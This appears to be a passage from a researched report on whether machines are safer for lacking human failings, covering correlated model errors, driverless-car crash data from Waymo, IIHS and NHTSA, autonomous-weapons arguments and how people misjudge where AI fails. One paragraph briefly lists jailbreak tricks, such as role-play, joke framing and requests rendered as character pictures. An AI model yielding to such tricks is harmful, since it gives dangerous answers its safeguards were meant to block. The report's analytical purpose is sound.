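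The worry is called *algorithmic monoculture*, and *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces its formal statement to Kleinberg and Raghavan in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

Raghavan has since helped show that monoculture is hard to measure. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that agreement between models means little until one decides how much agreement to expect. If two models are each right on 80% of questions and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 4%. But if half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model independently gets 60% of the rest right, each is still right on 80% overall. Both are now wrong on 8% of questions, and the increase comes entirely from the variation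 in difficulty.

When Jo and colleagues adjusted Kim and colleagues' data for question difficulty, most of the apparent excess agreement shrank, and some became slightly negative. They also found that this correction can hide a blind spot shared by every model, because researchers usually infer difficulty from the models' own answers and would therefore count those questions as hard. OpenAI's models looked unrelated when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, but not when they added models from other companies. We cannot tell from the data which explanation is right.

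The same problem affects *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), where the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions. A surprising event makes almost all forecasters, human or machine, wrong in the same direction, so part of that correlation would appear in any group of forecasters.

For someone who uses one model to check another, how often both are wrong matters more than why. In the example above, both models are wrong on 8% of questions, while a user who assumed their errors were independent would expect 4%. There is less evidence on whether models' errors overlap more than people's do. Kim and colleagues cite a study of creative tasks by Wenger and Kenett, in which models' responses resembled each other much more than people's did. But the six models in *An Exam for Active Observers* succeeded on largely different puzzles.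 The case for correlated failure is therefore strongest for copies of a single model and weaker for models from different makers.

### Failures that people share

People also make some errors that seem peculiar to machines. Schneier and Sanders concede that small changes in a question can greatly change a model's answer, but add that the wording of an opinion poll affects people in the same way. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and models made similar errors on simple cause-and-effect problems when changing one word made a different answer correct. People who got a problem wrong the first time were much more likely to get it wrong again, so guessing and inattention cannot fully explain their errors.

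Models can even be more consistent than people. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people gave matching answers to differently worded versions of questions about values about 85% of the time. One model did so about 90% of the time, and the other eight always did. On a question about interest in politics, reversing the order of the options changed the share of people choosing one of them by 4.4 percentage points. The reversal barely affected three of the models, but it changed the share for a Mistral model by 10.6 points.

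Schneier and Sanders mention other similarities. Some models remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle, as people may. Many of the tricks that make models break their rules, such as pretending to be someone else or passing a request off as a joke, also work on people. Other tricks would not fool a person. One group of researchers got models to answer dangerous questions by presenting them in pictures made of typed characters.

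## What happens to total risk when human failings are removed

Replacing a person with a machine changes risk in two directions, and a simple sum keeps track of both:

machine risk = human risk − failures removed + failures added

*Failures removed* is the harm from errors that people make and the machine avoids, such as crashes caused by drunk driving. *Failures added* is the harm from errors that the machine makes in situations a person would have handled. All the quantities have to describe the same task, conditions and type of harm, for example serious-injury crashes per million miles of city driving.

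A machine that never gets tired or angry avoids the failures those states cause, but its total risk also depends on the failures it adds. If only the avoided failures are counted, any such machine looks safer than people. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 30 of them because of drink or fatigue. A machine that avoids those 30 but adds 10 of its own has 80 crashes, while one that avoids the same 30 but adds 50 has 120. Both could truthfully be advertised as never drunk or tired, though only the first is safer than human drivers.

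### What the 94% figure measured

Supporters of driverless cars often say that human error causes 94% of crashes. If that were true, and machines prevented all of those crashes without causing any new ones, only 6 in every 100 crashes would remain.

The figure comes from a survey by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. Its investigators examined 5,470 crashes from 2005 to 2007, a sample that represents about 2.2 million nationwide. They normally chose a single "critical reason" for each crash, which is often the last failure in the chain of events leading to it. They assigned this reason to a driver in 94% of cases, to a vehicle in about 2%, and to the environment in about 2%. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) tells readers not to interpret the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

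*Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) describes one of the survey's own cases, in which a driver took a wet downhill bend in a 1993 Toyota Camry, hit standing water and slid across the road into a utility pole. The investigators gave the bald rear tyres as the critical reason, but they also listed the wet road and the car's speed, which was too high for the conditions. The survey therefore counts this crash among the 2% it assigns to vehicles, although the driver might have avoided it by going slower. Many of the crashes in the 94% may likewise have had causes besides the driver, so the figure is neither an estimate of how many crashes machines would prevent nor a limit on how many they could.

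In *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes* (Robohub, 2014), the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith traced several versions of the claim. He wrote that NHTSA officials had told him they deliberately avoid speaking of causes in this context. He added that automation moves some error from the driver to the designer.

Tiredness played little part in the 94% of crashes in which a driver was the critical reason. Of those crashes, 41% involved a failure to notice something, often through distraction, and 33% involved a bad decision, such as going too fast. Sleep and similar lapses accounted for 7%.

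### What better eyesight and sobriety would prevent

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers finance, used the same survey to ask how many crashes driverless cars would avoid if they saw better than people but otherwise drove like them. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, sorted the drivers' errors into five categories, and one crash could fall into several:

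- sensing and perceiving, such as not noticing a hazard
- predicting, such as misjudging what another driver will do
- planning and deciding, such as speeding
- execution, such as steering too sharply
- incapacitation, which covers drink, drugs, medical emergencies and falling asleep

"What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?" (2020) assumes that driverless cars would prevent every crash that involved incapacitation (10% of the total) and every crash in which the only errors were in sensing (23%). Together these make up 33% of crashes, so the other 67% would still happen. Press reports from June 2020 give 24% for sensing and 34% for the total because the figures changed slightly before publication.

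Incapacitation, the category closest to the claim that machines never get drunk or tired, covers only one crash in ten. This is probably too low for driving as a whole, because the survey left out crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., when drinking and sleepiness are likely to cause a larger share of crashes. The share also depends on whether one counts crashes or deaths. The deaths in alcohol-impaired crashes that NetChoice cites were about 30% of American road deaths in 2023.

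Anger is harder to find in the data. Planning and deciding errors played a part in 41% of crashes, and the most common were speeding (23%) and illegal manoeuvres (15%). Following too closely and other aggressive driving accounted for 3% each. Some of these drivers may have been angry, but people also speed because they are late. A machine without anger would speed too if its designers let passengers choose a faster journey. Mueller and colleagues warned designers against giving in to such preferences.

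Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition of self-driving companies and advocacy groups, objected to the institute's assumption, saying that nobody intended to build cars that speed. Developers can program a car to obey the law, and PAVE (2020) calculated that this would raise the preventable share from the 34% in the early reports to 72%, with speeding and illegal manoeuvres accounting for the additional 38%.

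PAVE was right that whether a car obeys speed limits is a design choice. But its 72% is on the high side, because adding 23% and 15% assumes that no driver was both speeding and making an illegal manoeuvre. The four types of planning error listed above add up to 44%, not 41%, so some crashes in the institute's data involved more than one. PAVE also assumed that a law-abiding car would avoid the crash even when the driver had made other mistakes. The two sides are closer than the headlines suggested, since the institute's co-author Jessica Cicchino told Reuters (*Self-driving cars could only prevent a third of US crashes, study shows*, 2020) that the aim was to show what would happen if designers did not deal with these errors.

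Out of 100 crashes, the different assumptions give these results:

| Crashes that machines prevent | Prevented | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| All those with a driver as the critical reason | 94 | 6 |
| Sensing-only, incapacitation, speeding and illegal manoeuvres (PAVE) | 72 | 28 |
| Sensing-only and incapacitation (Mueller and colleagues) | 33 | 67 |
| Incapacitation only | 10 | 90 |

Every row sets the failures added by machines at zero. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) acknowledges that even the one-third reduction would need perfect sensors and systems that never malfunction. If machines added 40 crashes of their own, the total would be 46 on the most optimistic row and 107, worse than human driving, on the institute's assumptions.

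A machine that never tires can still fail. In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The car had trouble identifying her at the side of the road, did not predict that she would cross, and did not take the right evasive action. Federal investigators later found that the employee supervising the car had been looking at a phone. Automation had not removed the risk of human inattention, because the car still relied on a person to catch its mistakes. Partly automated systems sold to the public, such as Ford's BlueCruise, also need an alert driver, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that the monotony of supervising them can itself cause fatigue.

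### Waymo's measured record

A measured crash rate reflects both the human failings removed and the new failures added, at least those that lead to crashes, so there is no need to estimate each separately. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It also reports 82% fewer crashes involving any injury and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off.

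The company puts the difference in serious crashes at 55. A reduction of 94.8% then implies about 55 ÷ 0.948 = 58 crashes for human drivers and 3 for Waymo. Because three is a small count, the percentage is uncertain. If such crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, the long-run average over that distance could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8, which would put the true reduction between about 85% and 99%. Even 85% would be a very large improvement. New kinds of failure can account for at most the three serious crashes that occurred.

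Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with NHTSA, and bases its figures for human drivers on police records and mileage from the same areas. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for crashes with any injury, assuming that 32% go unreported, but makes no such adjustment for serious injuries.

The comparison has several limits:

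- It covers surface streets only, because the cars had driven too few freeway miles.
- It does not report deaths separately, because there are too few miles to compare them.
- None of the cities has much snow, and the human figures are not adjusted for time of day.
- It counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo car, so it would miss a case where the car made two other vehicles collide.
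- The human figures include drivers who were drunk, distracted or asleep.

The last point matters to a passenger deciding whether to take a taxi or drive. For a sober, attentive driver, the difference would probably be smaller than 95%, but Waymo says there is no adequate mileage data to calculate it.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the IIHS, used a different method to check Waymo's safety record in *Rise of the machines*. They read descriptions of hundreds of driverless-car incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's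 rate was slightly higher than the human one, though on very little data.

About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which Teoh and colleagues give as one reason fewer people were hurt. They write that having a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a driverless service "safe". But their results support Waymo's central claim, and they used only the company's mileage figures, not its comparison. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whom Waymo (2026) quotes in an earlier update, said the consistency of the results across cities strengthens the conclusions.

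Waymo's 95% and the institute's projection of 33% could both be right, because they measure different things. The projection covered crashes across the country, including on freeways, that were serious enough for an ambulance call and a tow truck. It assumed that every vehicle would drive itself and take the same risks as people. Waymo's figure covers serious injuries on selected city streets, where most of the other drivers are human. Waymo also designs its cars to keep to the speed limit, as PAVE said developers would.

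Waymo's results suggest that sobriety and alertness explain only part of its success. If incapacitation contributes to roughly a tenth of crashes, or even three tenths, removing it could not alone produce reductions of 82% or 95%. Most of the improvement must come from other factors, such as better hazard detection, lower speeds and more cautious decisions. An advertisement that emphasises drink and fatigue may therefore lead people to believe, correctly, that these taxis are safer, but for the wrong reason. Someone who accepted that reasoning would be equally confident in a driverless car with poor sensors and bad judgement.

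The improvement also differs by type of crash. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end collisions make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes and about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. In most of them the Waymo car is probably the one in front, and automating that car does not make the driver behind it less tired. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of hitting the vehicle ahead was 91% lower than that of human drivers, while its rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower.

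### Failures that the crash record misses

In the year Waymo published these figures, its cars repeatedly made mistakes that most adults would expect a competent driver to avoid.

In May 2026 Waymo recalled cars because they could drive into floodwater. About two weeks later it suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas during extreme weather (SFist, 2026). At least one car in Atlanta had to be recovered (Fox Business, *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*). The next day Waymo took its taxis off freeways in four areas because of problems at construction sites. In June it recalled more than 3,800 vehicles (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Some had driven past ramp closure signs and into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles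 entered freeway construction zones*).

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Shortly afterwards, a Waymo car used the shoulder of a freeway to try to pass police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, starting on 11 November. The state's motor vehicle department called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice, once for the closed-lane problem and once for a separate fault that could stop them from obeying police hand signals. Its temporary remedy for the closed-lane problem was to keep the cars off freeways.

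None of the eleven closed-lane incidents involved a collision or an injury, so they do not raise the crash count, but they still add to actual risk because people work in those lanes. Even if they had caused crashes, the 95% figure would not have included them, because it excludes freeways. If a passenger applied that figure to a freeway journey, their trust would lack what Lee and See call functional specificity.

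The size of the risk remains unclear. Waymo said in May that its cars passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, but that figure covers all roads, while the known incidents happened on freeways. Dividing the incidents by that figure would therefore not give a meaningful rate.

School buses have been a more persistent problem. American drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing, but Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped and then drove past. The company said it had finished correcting the software in November 2025, and it issued a formal recall in December. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the correction had worked, and said that most of the incidents had happened after it (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).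 *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, and that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March.

People also drive into floodwater and past school buses, often because they are impatient or not paying attention. Waymo's mistakes of this kind therefore count as added failures only to the extent that its cars make them more often than people do, or in places where people would not. The figures from Austin and Atlanta don't include how often human drivers passed the same buses. Waymo's mistakes clearly differ from people's in being correlated, since a software fault can affect a whole fleet. The school-bus inquiry shows that a correction sent to every car may not work.

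The most serious example involved another company, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise explained in its recall notice that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and therefore tried to move the car out of traffic. Doing so is sensible after most minor collisions, but here it probably added to the woman's injuries, as Teoh and colleagues note. A human driver might have panicked or fled, but one who had just seen a person disappear under the bonnet would be unlikely to pull over with her still there.

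Cruise ended driverless operations that month. The company lost its permits to carry passengers and to test without a human operator, according to a paper from the California State Assembly. It is still uncertain whether Cruise's cars crashed more or less often than human drivers, because Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Of the companies in the IIHS study, only Waymo did. Waymo's record is therefore evidence about Waymo and not about driverless cars in general, even though none of them can drive drunk.

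### Weapons without anger, fear or compassion

For weapons, the argument about missing emotions is moral as well as practical. Frightened soldiers shoot too soon, and angry ones take revenge. The best-known case for replacing some soldiers with machines is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He argued that robots could eventually obey the laws of war more reliably than people do, though he did not claim they would behave perfectly.

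Arkin drew on a US Army medical service survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels.

As a rough calculation, suppose half the soldiers are angry and mistreat civilians at twice the rate of the rest. If the overall rate is 10% and the calm soldiers' rate is r, then (½ × 2r) + (½ × r) = 10%, so r is about 6.7%. If anger caused the difference, making every soldier calm would cut mistreatment by a third, from 10% to about 6.7%.

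Some of the remaining risk has causes that might also affect a machine. Arkin's list of reasons for war crimes includes revenge after heavy losses, unclear orders and the lack of a clearly defined enemy. A robot would not seek revenge, but it would still be dangerous if its orders were unclear and it could not reliably recognise the enemy.

Arkin's argument about fear is stronger. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car approaching too fast may have seconds to decide whether it carries a bomb, and waiting could be fatal. A robot's owner can accept losing it, so its designers can make it hold fire until it is more certain. But this advantage depends on the designers choosing caution, not just on the robot's lack of fear, and an army that valued its expensive robots more than foreign civilians might choose otherwise.

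Arkin also argued that stress makes people distort information to fit what they expect. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Frightened crew members had misread the data and reported that the plane was descending towards them, although the ship's computer system had correctly recorded it climbing.

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic replied to the argument in *Losing Humanity* (2012). Their main point about emotion was that a robot without anger would also lack compassion, which can stop soldiers from killing civilians. The report gives the example of a mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A person could recognise her fear and the children's game, but a robot might register two armed figures and someone running towards it. The report also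 warned that dictators could use such robots against their own people without worrying that the troops would refuse.

Any count of killings by human soldiers is already lower because compassion prevented some. If a machine replaces those soldiers and doesn't hold back in the same cases, the extra deaths count as new failures. Removing anger and removing compassion therefore have opposite effects on total risk, and nobody can tell from the absence of emotion alone which effect is larger.

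In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who became a defence analyst, describes how a girl of about five or six circled his sniper team in Afghanistan while pretending to herd goats. The team realised that she was reporting its position to Taliban fighters. Scharre writes that the laws of war might have allowed the soldiers to shoot her as a participant in the fighting, but none of them suggested it, whereas a robot that followed the law exactly might have fired.

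Designers could add a rule against shooting children that would not depend on anyone's mood. Arkin's proposed design also included a functional version of guilt, which would restrict a robot's use of weapons after it had caused more harm than expected. But a rule covers only the situations its designers thought of, and this guilt function responds after the harm. The team in Afghanistan needed no instruction for a case that few rule-writers would have foreseen. But human sympathy often fails, as the Iraq survey shows, so the comparison should be with soldiers as they are, not with the best of them.

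Scharre's other concern is how far a failure can spread before someone stops it. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he argued that identical weapons may all make the same mistake. The number of wrongful attacks from a shared fault is roughly

weapons with the fault × attacks per minute × minutes until people stop them

One soldier who wrongly fires once a minute for two minutes makes two wrongful attacks. A hundred weapons with the same fault, firing at the same rate for ten minutes, make a thousand. The machines could be much less likely to fail on any given day and still cause more deaths over time.

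Existing weapons have failed in ways that did not involve anger or revenge. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, after the system misidentified the planes as missiles. People were supervising the batteries, but they had very little time to question its output.

Nobody can yet calculate the total risk for autonomous weapons as Waymo and the IIHS have done for taxis. That would require a count of wrongful attacks by machines and by soldiers in similar battles, and no public record of that kind exists. Test results would be a poor substitute, because an enemy has every reason to find the situations a weapon handles badly and create them on purpose.

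## What people believe about how machines fail

Waymo's advertising stresses that its technology never gets drunk or tired, although sobriety and alertness explain only part of its safety record. The public may not reason the same way. The argument's third premise is that people give machines credit for lacking human failings and overlook the failings machines have instead. These are separate claims, and either could be true without the other. For example, a nurse may think a drug pump is more reliable than a tired colleague and still know exactly when the pump tends to go wrong.

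Researchers have studied the credit mostly by using questionnaires and by changing a source's label from "human" to "AI". They have studied the blind spot by asking people to predict what an AI will get right. These predictions give firmer results because researchers can compare them with the AI's actual answers.

### The machine heuristic

Someone who relies on the machine heuristic may assume that a booking program is accurate and impartial without checking its work. *A multilevel framework for AI governance* (2023) says that simple cues on a screen are enough to trigger these assumptions. It cites research by Sundar and Kim to explain why people sometimes trust a machine with personal information more readily than they trust a person.

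To measure how strongly someone holds the heuristic, researchers ask how far they agree with a set of statements. *Are you aware of what you are watching?* (2022) used three: that machines are more objective than people, that they make better decisions about ethics, and that a machine's decision does not cause damage to others. The statement about damage comes close to felt safety, but people's answers to the three did not fit together well. Cronbach's alpha, a statistic for how consistently a set of statements measures one thing, was 0.56, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. For three statements,

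alpha = 3r ÷ (1 + 2r)

where r is the average correlation between two of them. An alpha of 0.56 implies a correlation of only about 0.3, so people who thought machines objective did not necessarily think them harmless.

Yang and Sundar developed a more careful scale in *Machine heuristic* (2024), using three surveys. They based its statements on a definition of the concept and on 270 people's answers to open questions. They then used ratings from another 448 people to group the statements, and confirmed the grouping with a further 411. The final scale has seven statements. Yang and Sundar also identified six groups of words describing machines that contribute to the heuristic: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex.

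The popular picture of machines is partly unflattering, since it includes "rigid" and "superfluous." Someone who thinks machines are rigid has a reason to expect trouble with an unusual case. None of the six labels refers to fatigue or emotion. People might call machines efficient because they never tire and fair because they have no temper, but they might equally mean that machines are fast and apply the same rules to everyone.

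### What the AI label changes

If people apply the heuristic whenever they meet a machine, they should rate the same work more highly when it carries an AI label. Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, tested this with 233 people. Each participant saw a short tweet whose factual claim was either accurate or inaccurate. The tweet appeared in the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. Participants then rated the source's credibility, objectivity, bias and accuracy.

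People who endorsed the heuristic more strongly gave better ratings on all four measures, but the label made no significant difference across the whole group. This makes the link with the heuristic harder to interpret, because some participants were rating a human journalist, and a belief about machines should not make a human journalist seem more accurate. The questionnaire may partly measure a general willingness to trust. Jung and colleagues did find that the label mattered among people who scored high on the heuristic, but they had not planned that analysis, so the finding needs to be tested again.

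A larger experiment had a similar result. Waddell (2026), in *The effects of AI attribution, source priming, and story topic*, told 820 people that a news story came from either a person or an AI. The stories were either data-focused or polarizing. The named source had no significant effect on most measures.

People can also think a machine is better than a human in one respect without trusting it more overall. In *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?*, readers thought AI journalists were less biased than human ones but trusted the human journalists more. All three experiments concern news, where a mistake rarely puts the reader in physical danger, so they are weak evidence about how safe a patient feels with a surgical robot.

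### Expecting perfection

People who hold a related belief, the *perfect automation schema*, compare machines with perfection instead of with people. *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale* (Gibson, Capiola and colleagues, 2023) describes the schema as high initial expectations of automated systems combined with low forgiveness once they fail. The scale updates a questionnaire from *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues, 2015). The two parts need to be measured separately because a person can expect a lot from a machine and still forgive an occasional error. Someone who held both parts strongly would feel very safe until the first visible failure and much less safe afterwards.

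In *Human Learning about AI* (2025), the economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux asked people how likely ChatGPT was to have answered particular mathematics problems correctly. Participants put the probability at exactly 100% in 43% of cases. When other participants made the same predictions about a randomly chosen person, they did so in only 14% of cases.

Only 3% of participants gave ChatGPT 100% on every problem, so this was not blind faith in the system. The average prediction was 80%, close to ChatGPT's real score of 82%, but people were often certain about individual answers without good reason.

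### The missing experiment on fatigue and emotion

None of these results shows that people judge machines more favorably *because* machines lack anger and fatigue. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly by asking two groups to judge the same system and telling only one that it never tires. Changing a label from "human" to "AI" is a poor substitute, because it may also change what people assume about speed, knowledge and impartiality.

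The idea that AI systems feel safer because they lack anger and fatigue is an inference. It is plausible, since people call machines efficient and fair, and companies presumably advertise tirelessness because they expect it to reassure customers. But advertising claims do not always change what people believe, even when they are plausible.

The direct test could also miss the belief's effect, because almost everyone already knows that software does not sleep and a reminder might change nothing. A better experiment would add a third group and tell them that the system's answers can get worse over a long conversation, which is true of many language models. If this sharply raised their estimates of harm, they had probably been counting on steady performance.

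### How people project human difficulty onto AI

The evidence is much better on whether people can tell where a machine will fail. Dreyfuss and Raux's model of human projection starts with a sensible way of judging people. An observer assumes that a person has a certain level of ability, that each task has a certain difficulty, and that the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Solving a hard problem is therefore strong evidence of high ability, and failing an easy one is strong evidence of low ability. Standardized school tests rely on similar assumptions to estimate students' ability.

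The trouble starts when the observer applies this to an AI and uses the wrong difficulties:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

The number λ (lambda) is the degree of projection. At 0, the observer judges the AI entirely on its own terms. At 1, the observer assumes that whatever is hard for people is hard for the AI.

Dreyfuss and Raux also show why a reasonable person might project. Suppose someone starts from the guess that a task is as hard for the AI as for people and then gets some imprecise information about the AI itself. The best way to combine the two gives

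λ = N ÷ (N + S)

where N is the variance, or noise, in the information about the AI, and S is the variance of the starting guess, meaning how far the person thinks AI difficulty might stray from human difficulty. If N and S are equal, λ is 0.5. For a novice whose information is three times as noisy, it is 0.75. On this account, projection is what people fall back on when they know little about a system.

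A made-up example shows how projection affects trust. Suppose a system gets 80% of the items people find easy right, and 80% of the items they find hard. Its user assumes that it is either strong or weak and thinks the two equally likely. A strong system would get 98% of easy items and 80% of hard ones right, and a weak system would get 89% and 40%.

The user then sees the system solve a hard item. A strong system is twice as likely as a weak one to do this, so the user now thinks there is a two-thirds chance that it is strong. The success rate the user expects on easy items becomes (2/3 × 98%) + (1/3 × 89%) = 95%. In 100 easy items, the user would expect 5 errors and get 20. Other first impressions lead to these expectations:

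| What the user sees | Expected success on easy items | Expected success on hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 94% | 60% |
| A hard item solved | 95% | 67% |
| An easy item solved | 94% | 61% |
| A hard item failed | 91% | 50% |
| An easy item failed | 90% | 46% |
| Actual rate | 80% | 80% |

In every case the user trusts the system too much on easy items and too little on hard ones. More experience would not help a user who considered only the strong and weak types. Over a long run with equal numbers of easy and hard items, the system's record would fit the strong type better, and the user would end up expecting it to get 98% of easy items right. To judge the system correctly, the user would have to consider a third type, for which both kinds of item are equally hard.

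### Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5, on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people. It failed nearly as often on problems that few adults got wrong as on problems that many got wrong.

In the experiment, 911 people predicted how well ChatGPT would do on a set of problems, and 222 predicted how well a randomly chosen person would do. Each participant tried ten problems, then estimated the chance that ChatGPT or the other person had solved them. More accurate predictions earned more money. On average, people gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest. Its actual success rate was about 82% on both, so people were roughly 8 points too optimistic about the easiest problems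 and 17 points too pessimistic about the hardest.

Participants also revised their predictions in line with the model. After seeing whether ChatGPT had solved one problem, they re-estimated its chances of solving a different, difficult one. Their estimates rose more when it had solved a hard problem than an easy one, and fell more when it had failed an easy problem than a hard one.

Participants expected ChatGPT to do better than people at every level of difficulty. As problems got harder, predicted performance fell only half as steeply for ChatGPT as for people. But Dreyfuss and Raux found almost the same pattern among the most optimistic tenth of those predicting human performance. People seem to have pictured ChatGPT as a very good student, with a very good student's weak spots. A supervisor who thinks this way assumes the system is highly capable and checks the wrong work, looking for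 errors where a very good student would make them.

These figures describe one old model on one subject, and leading models now do far harder mathematics. The mismatch now appears in other tasks, such as counting objects in pictures. Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection a mistake in itself. A person who ignored human difficulty and learned about each kind of task separately would eventually form more accurate beliefs, but might take much longer to do so.

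### Human-like and machine-like presentation

The next experiment tested whether people could learn the pattern from experience. Participants assigned mathematics problems from an easier and a harder set to either a person or an AI. People answered 78% of the easier problems and 23% of the harder ones correctly, while the AI answered 66% of each set correctly. After 60 practice decisions, with the result shown each time, participants chose who would do a final ten problems of each kind.

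Giving the easier problems to people and the harder ones to the AI would yield an expected 14.4 correct answers out of 20 (7.8 + 6.6), compared with 13.2 if the AI did everything and 10.1 if people did. A person who projects fully cannot settle on this best option because, having seen the AI beat people on hard problems, they conclude that it has more ability and must be better at the easy ones too.

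Fifty-nine participants saw the AI presented as Morgan, which had a human-like logo and typed out its sample answers. Another 58 saw it presented as a "black box", with instructions that avoided describing it in human terms. More of the Morgan group gave everything to the AI (34%, compared with 15% of the black-box group), and fewer chose the best split (55%, compared with 73%).

This result fits poorly with a simple version of the machine heuristic, which implies that people will trust a system more when it seems more like a machine. People delegated too much to the human-like version, even though they all knew it was an AI. They also expected less of the black box from the start, but the difference in how many people delegated everything to the AI remained after Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for that.

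The evidence for better choices is weaker. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box again reduced the share who gave everything to the AI, but it did not increase the share who chose the best split. Dreyfuss and Raux think many participants misjudged which problems people found harder, so they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample. Their explanation is reasonable, but the improvement appeared only after this change, and in only 117 people.

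### Parenting advice that misses the point

People can project more than human ideas of difficulty onto machines. Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData, chooses from answers that staff have already checked. When it fails, it usually gives a sound answer to a different question. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where to install the seat, or a discussion of baby food brands. Neither answer helps that parent, but a person who misheard the question would be more likely to give the first.

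Dreyfuss and Raux used real exchanges like these in an experiment with 905 people who had children, were expecting one, or were trying to have one. Other parents had already rated how useful the answers were and how likely a reasonable person would be to make the same mistake. Every participant read three useful answers followed by two useless ones. About half the participants read useless answers that were understandable mistakes, and the rest read strange ones.

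Participants lost confidence in the chatbot after seeing either understandable or strange mistakes, but the drop was 80% larger after strange ones. Given a choice between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles, 49% of those who had seen understandable mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Within three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) had used it. Because so few people used the chatbot, the choice of link is better evidence.

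Dewey matches questions by its own measure of similarity, so a mistake that looks absurd to a parent doesn't necessarily mean that the chatbot is worse overall. Most of its answers were useful. Projection therefore made these parents too wary, whereas it made people too confident about ChatGPT on easy mathematics. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) found a similar preference with decision aids: people considered an aid more predictable, accurate and useful if it made mistakes only where people did than if it made them only where most people were right.

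### Judging one answer from another

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements across 79 kinds of task, including law, literature, logic puzzles and ethics. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then gave a new estimate.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change anyone's mind about whether it could answer the other. Most people, for example, learn nothing about a model's arithmetic from its ability to answer a question about a television comedy. Vafa and colleagues therefore concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds, and could predict many of the changes from the text of the questions. They also predicted that people would change their minds more readily after a wrong answer than after a right one.

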